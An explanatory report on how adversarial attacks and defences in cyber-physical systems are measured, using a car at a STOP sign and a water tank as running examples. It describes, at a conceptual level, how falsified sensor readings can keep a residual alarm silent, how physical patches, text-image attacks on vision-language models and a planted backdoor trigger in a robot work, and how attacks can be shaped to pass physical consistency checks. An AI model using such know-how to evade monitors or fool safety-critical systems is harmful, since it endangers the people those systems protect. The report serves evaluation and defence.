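# Metrics for adversarial attacks and defences in cyber-physical systems

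## Cyber-physical systems, attacks on them and what there is to measure

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the sensors, software and actuators that monitor and control it. Actuators, such as valves, motors and brakes, act on the process. Modern cars, power grids, water works, factory robots and insulin pumps are all cyber-physical systems. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021), Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006. Feedback control is much older; the steam governor dates from 1788.

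Engineers now use machine learning in many of these systems to read camera images, forecast electricity demand or detect odd sensor readings. An attacker can provoke mistakes in the learned models, and in a cyber-physical system a mistake can cause a collision or a flood. Researchers report the results of such attacks, and of defences against them, in many units, such as the share of images a model gets wrong, litres spilled, alarms per day or seconds until the system recovers. A defence that looks excellent in one of these units can look useless in another.

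### The control loop

A sensor measures the process, software interprets the measurement, a controller selects an action, and an actuator carries it out. The action changes the process, and the sensor measures it again. This report uses two examples throughout.

The first example is a car approaching a STOP sign. A camera photographs the road, and an object detector (a model that finds and labels objects in an image) checks the photograph for signs. If it detects a STOP sign, the controller plans the braking and the brakes slow the car. The next photograph shows the same sign from closer.

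The second is a water tank, 80 cm tall. A sensor reports the water level to a controller, which runs the pump that fills the tank and switches the pump off when the reading reaches, say, 70 cm. A machine-learning model, separate from the controller, predicts the next sensor reading. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the residual, and the system raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a set limit, the alarm threshold.

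*Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of acid with an alarm that sounds when the residual, the difference between the reported and predicted levels, exceeds 5 cm. The model predicts 60 cm. An attacker adds 12 cm to a true reading of 58 cm, so the reported level is 70 cm, the residual is 10 cm and the alarm sounds. The attacker then also falsifies a second sensor, which the model uses for its prediction. The residual falls to 3 cm and the alarm does not sound, although the first reading is still wrong by 12 cm.

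The residual also does not show the direction of the harm. In the water tank, readings that are 12 cm too high make the pump stop at a true level of 58 cm, leaving the tank underfilled. Readings that are 12 cm too low would keep the pump running until 82 cm, which is above the rim.

### Where an attacker can enter

Cardenas identifies eight points of attack on the control loop. An attacker can send false sensor readings, or can delay or block true ones on their way to the controller. The attacker can also take over the controller, delay its commands, or take over the actuator. Finally, the attacker can physically damage the process, cut the link to the supervising computers, or impersonate those computers to change the controller's settings.

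Some attacks on sensors don't involve breaking into the system. Cardenas describes loudspeakers that disturb a drone's gyroscope. Putting stickers on a STOP sign is a similar attack, since the camera works correctly but records a scene that the attacker has altered.

Experiments usually cover only one or two of these routes. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), which presents a way to harden models, tests both corrupted sensor measurements and direct changes to the model's input. The difference matters when reading results, because someone who can edit the model's input directly already has access to the computer and can make changes that no sticker or loudspeaker could produce.

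Records of real attacks on control systems are imprecise even about physical harm. In 2000 a disgruntled contractor sent false radio commands to the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire in Queensland. Cardenas puts the spill at more than 750,000 gallons, while Wang and colleagues put it at about 800,000 litres, less than a third as much. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, concealed the harm it did. Cardenas reports that in one version of the worm, the attackers recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data and replayed them to the monitors throughout the attack. Neither attack needed to fool a machine-learning model. Wang and colleagues found that real attacks that fool such models were still rare in 2023, so the figures for them come almost entirely from experiments.

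### What the attacker knows

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an adversarial example as an input that stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The change to the input is called the perturbation. It might be a few stickers on the STOP sign or a few centimetres added to a reading in the tank.

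How impressive such an example is depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to query the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge is somewhere between the two.

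Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of grey-box or black-box in the papers they reviewed, and wrote their own. Under their definition, a black-box attacker may hold some or all of the training data. Two papers can therefore each report 90% success for a "black-box" attack when one attacker had the training data and the other had none of it.

Researchers also disagree about which attackers to consider. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their review because outsiders rarely learn enough about a working plant to carry them out. NIST concedes that white-box knowledge is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test the worst case. Both positions are sensible for different purposes. A white-box result is a better guide to how badly a defence could fail, while a black-box result is closer to a forecast but only as good as the guess about the attacker. Worst-case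 tests should also include an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### One model or the whole system

Component-level measurements cover only the output of one model. For the car, that could be the share of photographs in which the detector misses the sign. System-level measurements cover what the whole system does, such as whether the car stops at the line.

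The two need different tests. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what its sensors read next. For example, whether a car brakes affects how large a sign appears in the next frame, where the detector has another chance to recognise it. Testing on stored photographs leaves out this feedback. Wang and colleagues criticise the field for relying so heavily on stored datasets and ask for trials on physical testbeds or real systems. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed attacks on autonomous systems that depend on cameras, and likewise found that few surveys had followed a threat through all the layers of such a system.

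The attack success rate is a common component-level metric, the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated rule. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues call much the same ratio the evasion rate. The rate means different things in the two running examples. In the tank, the model is the alarm, so an attack that fools it also goes undetected. In the car, an attack can fool the detector into missing the sign, but another system on board may still detect the attack.

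### True and false alarms

Suppose the tank's alarm system checks one reading a minute for about a week, 10,000 readings in all, and an attacker falsifies 100 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 (true alarms) | 10 (missed attacks) | 100 |
| No attack | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (rightly silent) | 9,900 |

If a detector raises an alarm on 90 of 100 attacks and 198 of 9,900 normal readings, its recall, the share of attacks that set off the alarm, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of normal readings that set off the alarm, is 2%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 90 of 288, or about 31%. Many papers also give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 0.46 here.

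Even a false positive rate of 2% gives the operator more than one false alarm an hour, and over two thirds of all alarms are false because attacks are rare. This problem does not show up in the accuracy, the share of all readings that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is 97.9% for this detector, but it would be 99% for one that never raised an alarm. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, so these figures describe the detector at one threshold only.

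Researchers nonetheless commonly report accuracy. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 231 studies from cybersecurity in general and found that 87.4% reported accuracy, 72.7% reported recall and only 27.7% reported the false positive rate. The review warns that accuracy alone can hide poor performance on the rarer class, which in security work is normally the attacks.

### Hardening, detecting, recovering

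Hardening a model means changing it, often by further training, so that a perturbation moves its output less. The natural measure is the model's error under attack, reported alongside its error on clean inputs because hardening can increase the latter. Wang and colleagues describe one such test on simulated artificial pancreases, which control insulin doses. Zhou and colleagues built safety rules into the training of a model that detects harmful control actions, which reduced its error under attack by 54.2% on average without lowering its F1 score. *LogiC-Diff* reports both prediction error and the share of outputs that satisfy rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time such as "the level never stays above 75 cm for more than a minute".

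Detection methods leave the model unchanged and try to identify attacks, so they need the alarm measures above. A hardened sign detector that raises no alarms has no alarm precision or recall to measure. The categories sometimes overlap. In another study that Wang and colleagues review, Takiddin and colleagues hardened a model that uses smart meters to detect electricity theft. Its performance dropped by about 2.1% under attack, compared with 26.9% for earlier detectors. Such work needs both kinds of measure, since a detector that holds steady under attack may still raise too many false alarms when there is no attack.

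Recovery mechanisms are designed for attacks that have already got through. Cardenas gives the example of a virtual sensor. When the system detects a possible attack on the level sensor, it ignores the readings and runs the pump on the level that a physical model of the tank predicts. This can work for a short while, but the model is imperfect, and its error can grow the longer the pump runs without real measurements. Evaluating recovery therefore means measuring how long the system takes to return to normal and how far the process strays in the meantime, neither of which can be learned from counting alarms. Cardenas adds that a false alarm also triggers the switch, so someone has to check that the system stays safe when it ignores a sensor whose readings were correct.

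NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), written for people who run industrial plants and similar systems, also separates these aims, with distinct objectives for protecting components, detecting incidents, keeping functions going in bad conditions and restoring the system afterwards. It treats speed of recovery as a major mark of a good security programme. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, define resilient systems as ones that withstand disruption and stay functional while an adversary is at work. The usual machine learning metrics they list are accuracy, precision, recall and F1, none of which measures that ability.

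### What the reviews have found

Several reviews cover the field. The thesis *Systematic Literature Review of the Adversarial Attacks on AI in Cyber-Physical Systems* selects 45 of 134 papers from the Scopus database, classifies their attacks and defences, and surveys the metrics they used. *The ML-based sensor data deception targeting cyber physical systems* (2025) examines the use of machine learning to fake sensor data and its impact at system level, covering 13 approaches for attackers and 3 for defenders. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) draws on control theory, a largely separate tradition that studies how much performance a system can lose to an attacker who avoids detection.

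Wang and colleagues call F1, recall, precision and similar scores "no longer adequate" for a full assessment, and find the attack success rate unconvincing by itself. A reader also needs to know the size of the perturbation, how long it took to prepare, how well the attack transfers to other models and how far the victim's accuracy fell. They also point out that human operators at a plant watch the sensor curves on a screen, where a perturbation that evades the model may show up as an odd run of small peaks. Most papers don't check for this and claim success based only on the model's performance.

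*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports much the same situation for attacks on deep reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. It describes a field that has no common standard and pays a great deal of attention to performance scores, but too little to safety limits, computing requirements and real-time demands.

Wang and colleagues want a new metric that combines all the relevant elements. A single number probably wouldn't help, because someone would have to decide how many missed signs equal one collision, and the answer for a delivery robot is unlikely to suit a chemical plant. It seems safer to keep the questions separate and use at least one measure for each.

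| Question | Usual measures | In the car | In the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model fooled? | Attack success rate, fall in accuracy | Share of frames in which the detector misses the sign | Share of false readings that the model accepts |
| At what cost to the attacker? | Size of the perturbation, number of sensors altered, time to prepare | Area of the sign under stickers | Centimetres added or taken away |
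| Was harm done? | Collisions, damage, lost output | Metres travelled past the stop line | Litres spilled |
| Was it noticed? | Precision, recall, false positive rate | Whether a warning comes before the line | Whether an alarm comes before the overflow |
| Did the system recover? | Time to return to normal, largest deviation on the way | Seconds until the car is back under safe control | Minutes until the level is back in range |

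## Attack success rate and what it counts

Attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and papers differ over both its halves. The ratio in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, for example, leaves open whether an attacker gets credit for inputs that the model was misreading anyway. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use a stricter version that leaves those inputs out:

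ASR = inputs read correctly before the attack but misread under it ÷ inputs read correctly before the attack

Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs of road signs without an attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters the photographs, and the model misclassifies 450 of the 900 it had classified correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is 450/900, or 50%. Accuracy under attack, the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly, is 450/1,000, or 45%. The error rate under attack is 55%, which includes both the 450 photographs misclassified because of the attack and the 100 misclassified from the start.

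Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), here 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, provided the 100 misread photographs stay misread. In practice, a perturbation sometimes corrects a wrong answer. If that happened for 20 of these photographs, accuracy under attack would be 47%, and the ASR calculated from the two accuracies alone would be 430/900, or 47.8%, instead of 50%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checked this kind of estimate on 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks and found it too low by 3.09 percentage points on average.

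### Which inputs count

Some researchers also count inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies models that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of test signals. By that rule, the attack on the road signs has a success rate of 55%, and an attacker who did nothing would have a success rate of 10%.

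*RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 12 attacks on 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using tasks such as driving and robot grasping. Its ASR is the share of answers that are wrong under attack, including those that were already wrong without it. PhysPatch, an attack that changes only limited regions of the image, has an ASR of 33.0%. The models were wrong 32.9% of the time with no attack, so PhysPatch raised the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, although the ASR alone suggests that it succeeded a third of the time. Another attack, FOA-Attack, has an ASR of 48.1%. If it turned no wrong answers right, it turned about 15 of every 67 correct answers wrong, or 23%. *RedPhys* reports the error rate without an attack, so readers can subtract it from the ASR.

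*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers ASR to accuracy under attack because the latter depends on both a model's robustness and its clean accuracy. That is a good reason to use ASR when evaluating an attack, but clean accuracy also matters when choosing a model. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 50%, and model B has 70% and 40%. B looks more robust by ASR, but A classifies more signs correctly both without an attack (90% against 70%) and under one (45% against 42%).

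Other counting rules widen the spread. Suppose 800 of the 900 correctly read photographs show speed-limit signs and 100 show STOP signs, and the attack flips 360 of the speed-limit photographs and 90 of the STOP photographs. Suppose also that the attacker wanted the model to classify every photograph as a yield sign, and succeeded 45 times.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
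| Any misreading, among inputs first read correctly | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Any misreading, among all inputs | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Average of the rates for the two kinds of sign | (45% + 90%) ÷ 2 | 67.5% |
| Only the chosen misreading, among inputs first read correctly | 45 of 900 | 5% |

*SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on radar target recognition, leaves out the initial errors and then averages over classes in this way. It calls the result the fooling rate and notes that other papers call the same quantity attack success rate or error rate. Averaging over classes gives a rare sign the same weight as a common one, which seems reasonable for STOP signs.

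### Any error or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports both success rates for some of its attacks, as "flip ASR" and "target ASR", with the same denominator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a separate denominator for targeted attacks, excluding inputs that belong to the target class and inputs that the model already assigns to it, since neither needs an attack. The radio study's formula for targeted attacks has no such exclusion, so as written it would also count signals that really came from the target transmitter as successes.

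On three image sets, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen answer, needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones to reach the same ASR, although the gap shrank as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. A targeted ASR of 40% can therefore be more impressive than an untargeted ASR of 60%. The targeted attack can also be more dangerous, because some errors do more harm than others. In the water tank, for instance, only readings that are too low cause an overflow.

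A model's answer under attack can be wrong in three senses. It may differ from the model's answer before the attack, from the truth about the original input, or from the truth about the altered input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the change is small. In physical attacks, the change can be large. If stickers cover a STOP sign so thoroughly that a driver couldn't read it either, a model that fails to recognise it is wrong about the original sign but arguably not about the altered one.

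### Frames, runs and missions

A camera photographs the same sign many times, so the attack success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. *DecisionRobust* reports a rate per candidate, which counts each altered version of an input separately, and a rate per sample, which counts an input as a success if at least one of its altered versions works. If each of 100 signs has ten altered versions and exactly one of them works, the candidate rate is 10% and the sample rate is 100%.

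If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. They found that a published study of language models had compared a success rate of 0.89 for the best of 392 attempts with 0.31 for a single attempt by a rival method, and concluded that the first method was better.

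On the road, the calculation depends on the attacker's goal. Making a car see a phantom sign may take only one fooled frame. If frames were independent, a 10% chance of fooling each of 20 frames would give an 88% chance of success. Hiding a real sign may require fooling every frame, so even a 90% chance per frame would give only a 12% chance of success. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figures will be less extreme. But for cars that remember a sign once they have detected it, the per-frame rate still understates success with phantom signs and overstates success at hiding real ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) gives an example for such cars in which an attack that fools half the frames has a system-level success rate of 0% for hiding and 100% for a phantom. The study therefore counts one success or failure for each occasion on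 which the driver needs to react to a sign.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that high success at each stage of a task can still mean low success overall. If an attack lowers a robot's success at each of five stages by 9 points, from 99% to 90%, its success over the whole mission falls by 36 points, from 95% to 59%. The survey adds that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt, so a paper has to specify how it treats retries, time limits and human help.

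### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes and labels them, so its output can be partly right. The usual test of a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far right, the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. The prediction counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 and as a false positive at 0.75.

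Average precision (AP) usually measures how well a detector finds one class of object. To calculate it, one ranks the detections by confidence, works out the precision at each level of recall and takes the average, so a class that the detector always misses scores 0. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that definitions differ. They use AP for precision averaged over classes at one threshold, and mAP for the average of this AP over thresholds. The fall in mAP under attack is the standard measure of the attack's overall effect.

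The drop in mAP can be a bad guide to how dangerous an attack is. Suppose a detector has an AP of 0.8 for every class at both thresholds, and an attack shifts every box by 20 pixels, as above. AP stays at 0.8 at the lower threshold and drops to 0 at the higher one, so mAP falls from 0.8 to 0.4, yet the detector still finds every sign in roughly the right place. An attack that makes the detector miss every STOP sign but doesn't affect the other nine classes lowers mAP only from 0.8 to 0.72, even though the car may then drive straight through a junction.

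Counting missed objects and false detections avoids some of this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses, for attacks that hide objects, and the false positive rate for attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. The false positive rate is awkward for detectors because its denominator includes absent objects that the detector correctly doesn't report, and an image has no definite number of those.

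Some measures are designed for hiding attacks. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. Despite their names, a successful attack lowers both. Suppose 100 street scenes contain five objects each and an attack hides four in every scene. The image-level figure stays at 100%, the instance-level figure falls from 5 to 1, and the false negative rate is 80%. One study that Nguyen and colleagues cite counts an image as fooled only if every box disappears, so the success rate here would be 0%.

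### Numbers and rankings

Many models in cyber-physical systems output a number, such as a water level or a steering angle. The common measure of their error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the predicted and correct values. An attack's effect is the increase in MSE from clean to attacked inputs. The meaning of MSE varies between papers, however. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, among others, use it to measure the difference between the clean and altered images, which is the size of the attack rather than its effect.

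For steering, the error is the difference in degrees between the predicted and correct angles. Squaring it throws away its sign, and averaging throws away its timing. Compare three attacks over 100 frames, on a model that otherwise steers perfectly:

- a constant error of 2° to the left
- an error of 2° that alternates between left and right
- a single error of 20° in one frame

All three error patterns have an MSE of 4. The constant error, if it reaches the front wheels, moves an ordinary car about 2.6 metres sideways over 20 metres of road. The alternating errors largely cancel, and the car may barely respond to the single spike because it lasts only one frame. The mean absolute error distinguishes the spike (0.2°) from the other two patterns (2°), but the average signed error is needed to distinguish the constant error from the alternating ones.

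For numerical outputs, a tolerance determines whether an attack counts as a success. *DecisionRobust* treats a numerical score as correct when it lies within 0.5 of the reference value. The ASR therefore depends on the tolerance chosen. An attack that shifts every predicted water level by 4 cm has an ASR of 0% with a tolerance of 5 cm and 100% with a tolerance of 3 cm.

*Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) proposes scores for classifiers with many classes, based on how far an attack disturbs the model's ranking of possible answers. In the paper's example, ASR counts two attacks on a photograph of a toy poodle as equally successful. One makes the model answer "miniature poodle", with "toy poodle" second at a probability of 0.428. The other makes it answer "snowmobile", with the right answer outside the top five.

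Their defence reciprocal rank is (1 + P)/(R + 1), where R is the correct answer's rank under attack and P is its probability. The score is 0 if the correct answer drops out of the top five. The miniature poodle example scores 1.428/3, or 0.476, and the snowmobile example scores 0. The other score adapts normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research. It assigns each answer a relevance based on the model's output on the clean image, gives less weight to answers further down the list, and divides the total by the clean image's total. At the top rank, the two attacks score 0.977 and 0. A lower score means a stronger attack.

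Brama and colleagues then compared five attacks on an image classifier, using only successful examples. Top-1 accuracy was therefore zero for all five, but the new scores separated targeted attacks from the milder untargeted ones. Classes the model treats as similar are close in the ranking, even when confusing them would have serious physical consequences. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign look alike, so mistaking one for the other would probably rate as a mild error.

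### Transfer to another model

An attacker who can't inspect the target may build the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. The transfer success rate is the ASR on a model that the attacker did not build the attack on. A report of this rate should also give the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 900 photographs and 600 of them fool the surrogate. Of those 600, 150 also fool the target, and none of the other 300 do. The transfer rate is 17% of all the altered photographs, or 25% of those that fooled the surrogate. The higher figure is fair for an attacker who can test the photographs on the surrogate and discard the failures before using the rest.

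How much the target differs from the surrogate matters more. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish targets that differ in image resolution, in training data, in the backbone (the network that extracts visual features) or in the whole detection algorithm. They treat successful transfer to a different algorithm as evidence of a black-box attack, and transfer across the smaller differences as evidence of a grey-box one. A high transfer rate between two versions of one detector is weak evidence that the attack will work on a competitor's product. Three attacks on road signs had an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers but 6.67% on the commercial cars tested in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

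A transfer rate should also be reported with the success rate of a crude attack as a baseline. In *RedPhys*, where attackers prepared every altered image in advance and got one try, the best image perturbation had a success rate of 54.6%. Blending a picture of the wrong scene into the right one, with no optimisation or attempt at concealment, reached 44.8%. Two of the purpose-built attacks that had an effect did worse, at 43.3% and 42.7%.

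### Comparing success rates across threat models

Gao and colleagues argue that success rates mean something only under a defined threat model, and that readers cannot directly compare them across threat models or goals. Attackers differ in their knowledge, their access, how long their influence lasts and how close they must get, and they may want a failed task, a dangerous action or a particular movement. For example, one attack in the survey plants a backdoor during training, and a trigger later makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions that the attacker chose. It succeeded 58.4% of the time on average. Another places a small patch in the camera's view and cut task success by up to 100%. The patch needs no access to training data, but it only has to make the robot fail, and its figure is a maximum rather than an average.

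Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue, from measurement theory, that two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. Matching the threat models only partly meets these conditions. Suppose attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the program that judges success is 80% accurate on both. If its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 30% on one system, the reported ASR is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the other, the reported ASR is 46%, and the 14-point gap is due entirely to the judge's errors.

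*RedPhys* allows a fairly clean test of the argument because its attacks share the same 832 cases, models and scoring. The average ASR is 48.1% for FOA-Attack and 49.4% for FigStep. On one model, Seed-2.0-Mini, the rates are even closer, at 46.9% and 47.2%. FOA-Attack changes the pixels of the scene image, each by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. FigStep leaves the scene image unchanged and gives the model an extra image containing misleading text. An attacker therefore needs control of the camera image to use FOA-Attack and a way to submit a second image to use FigStep. A delivery robot that accepts images only from its own camera may be vulnerable to FOA-Attack but not FigStep, while the reverse could be true of a household assistant that accepts images from users.

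The equal ASRs of FOA-Attack and FigStep on the main benchmark were also a poor guide to which attack poses the greater threat to a given system, because the results differed under other conditions. A filter called FreqPure lowered FOA-Attack's average ASR across nine models from 48.1% to 42.4% but barely affected FigStep's. On a separate set of intuitive-physics questions, Lou and colleagues found that FOA-Attack had little effect, while FigStep's ASR was between 35% and 49%.

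Gao and colleagues are right about the usual case, but "cannot be compared" is slightly too strong. If two attacks have the same goal and inputs, and one succeeds more often with strictly less access and no larger a perturbation, it is the greater threat whatever one assumes about attackers. Such comparisons require the perturbation limits to match, and often they don't. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that some authors report ASR at a fixed limit, while others report the median perturbation an attack needs. It points to curves of robustness against perturbation size as an alternative to single figures.

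## The size, visibility and cost of an attack

Two attacks can have the same perturbation limit only if their perturbations are measured in the same way. The usual measures are norms, which turn a list of changes into one number. The L0 norm is the number of values changed. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

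Suppose a plant has four water tanks with one level sensor each, and an attacker changes the readings by +3, −4, 0 and 0 cm. Two readings have changed, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(9 + 16), or 5 cm, and L∞ is 4 cm. If a second attacker adds 3 cm to every reading, L0 is 4, L2 is 6 cm and L∞ is 3 cm.

| | Changes (cm) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | +3, −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second attack | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

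The first attack is smaller by L0 and L2, but the second is smaller by L∞. The right norm depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker has to break into each sensor separately, L0 is closest to the actual effort. Control engineers use a similar measure, the fewest channels an attacker must control to stay undetected. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a study of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, in which hiding an attack required control of 2.87 of 12 sensors on average. If an alarm checks each sensor against its own limit, L∞ matters more. A certified radius, the distance within which a proof guarantees that a model's answer won't change, also holds for one particular norm.

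L2 and L∞ also depend on units. If the first attacker changes a pressure reading by 0.05 bar as well, L2 stays close to 5. In pascals the same change is 5,000, which far outweighs the changes to the water levels. Researchers often avoid this problem by dividing each change by the sensor's standard deviation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which attacks a learned model of heat and coolant flow in a nuclear plant, allows changes of up to one standard deviation in at most 10 of 102 inputs.

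Even on scaled data, a norm doesn't measure how much a change alters the physical state the data describe. Reporting an open valve as closed changes one value by 1, but the data then describe a different physical state. Attacks under the same limit can also be harder on one system than on another. With L2 fixed at 0.4, the method in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) succeeded 91.2% of the time on data from SWaT and 25.6% on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed.

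### What people can see

For photographs, a small norm is supposed to mean that people won't notice the change, but norms predict this poorly. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness from 0 to 255. Identical images score 1.

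An attacker could brighten every pixel by 10 in a window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, or randomly raise or lower each pixel by 10. All three norms are the same for both attacks because every pixel changes by 10. SSIM is about 0.995 for the brightening and 0.72 for the noise, which matches how the attacks would look much better than the norms do.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features. Identical images score 0, so a stealthy attack has a low LPIPS, as well as a high SSIM. An attacker can also fool the network behind LPIPS, and indices of image quality can disagree, so *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine of them.

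The alternative is to ask people how visible an attack is. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) had 127 people rate how altered each image looked. For the SimBA-DCT attack, 82.34% of ratings were "not altered" or only slightly so, compared with 62.55% for ECLIPSE. More than half of participants considered images from the Square Attack "very much visible", even though the version tested limits the L∞ norm. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that such ratings are subjective, and describes the common practice of showing people the original image as well as the altered one. A driver passing an altered STOP sign doesn't have the original to compare it with. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) collected ratings and eye movements for physical attacks, and built an algorithm to predict how natural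 an attack looks to people.

Imperceptibility is the wrong standard for a sticker in plain sight. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, point out that physical perturbations have to be strong enough for a sensor to pick up. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that two patch attacks had an SSIM below 0.7 and were easy to see. But people are used to graffiti on road signs, and one attack that Wei and colleagues review imitates it. SSIM doesn't measure whether anyone would report the sign or clean it.

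Visibility means little for a pressure reading, because an operator cannot tell from the number alone that 4.2 bar should have been 4.3. The reading has to be judged by whether it is consistent with the other readings.

### What physics allows

In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data. They call an altered input feasible if it leaves unchangeable values alone, keeps the others within valid ranges and preserves the relations between them.

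A water tank shows why the relations matter. Suppose the tank has a base of 1 square metre, with 30 litres a minute flowing in and 10 flowing out. In one minute, the level should rise from 50 to 52 cm. An attacker who reports 49 cm creates a mismatch of 3 cm with the flow readings. If the attacker also reports an inflow of zero, the expected level becomes 49 cm and the mismatch disappears. The second attack is larger by all three norms, but it passes this check. A plant that also checks whether the pump is running could still detect it.

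Methods from image research can fail on physical systems. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), perturbations that easily fool image classifiers may not work against detectors of false data in power grids, where the altered readings must also obey physical laws and preserve the false data's intended effect.

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, give an example from computer networks. An attacker ties up a server by sending packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. To fool a detector, the attacker could change the minimum and maximum gaps to 22 and 28 seconds, 18 and 32, or 26 and 24. The first pair still does harm, the second lets the server disconnect, and the third is impossible because the minimum exceeds the maximum. If all three fool the detector,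 the ASR is 100%, but only one is a working attack.

Passing a physical check is weak evidence of stealth. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules extracted from SWaT's normal data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. A better measure would be how many of the attacker's options the rules remove. In the tank, the flow rule lets an attacker who controls the level and inflow readings choose only one of them freely. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) states that nobody measures this for conservation laws.

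### Patches, equipment and queries

Studies should give the size of a patch both in centimetres and as a share of the object. Wei and colleagues describe a 40 cm square patch that stops a detector from finding the person holding it. The same patch would cover about a third of a STOP sign 75 cm across, but less than 2% of the side of a large van. The patch's share of the camera image is less useful, because it roughly quadruples each time the car halves its distance from the sign.

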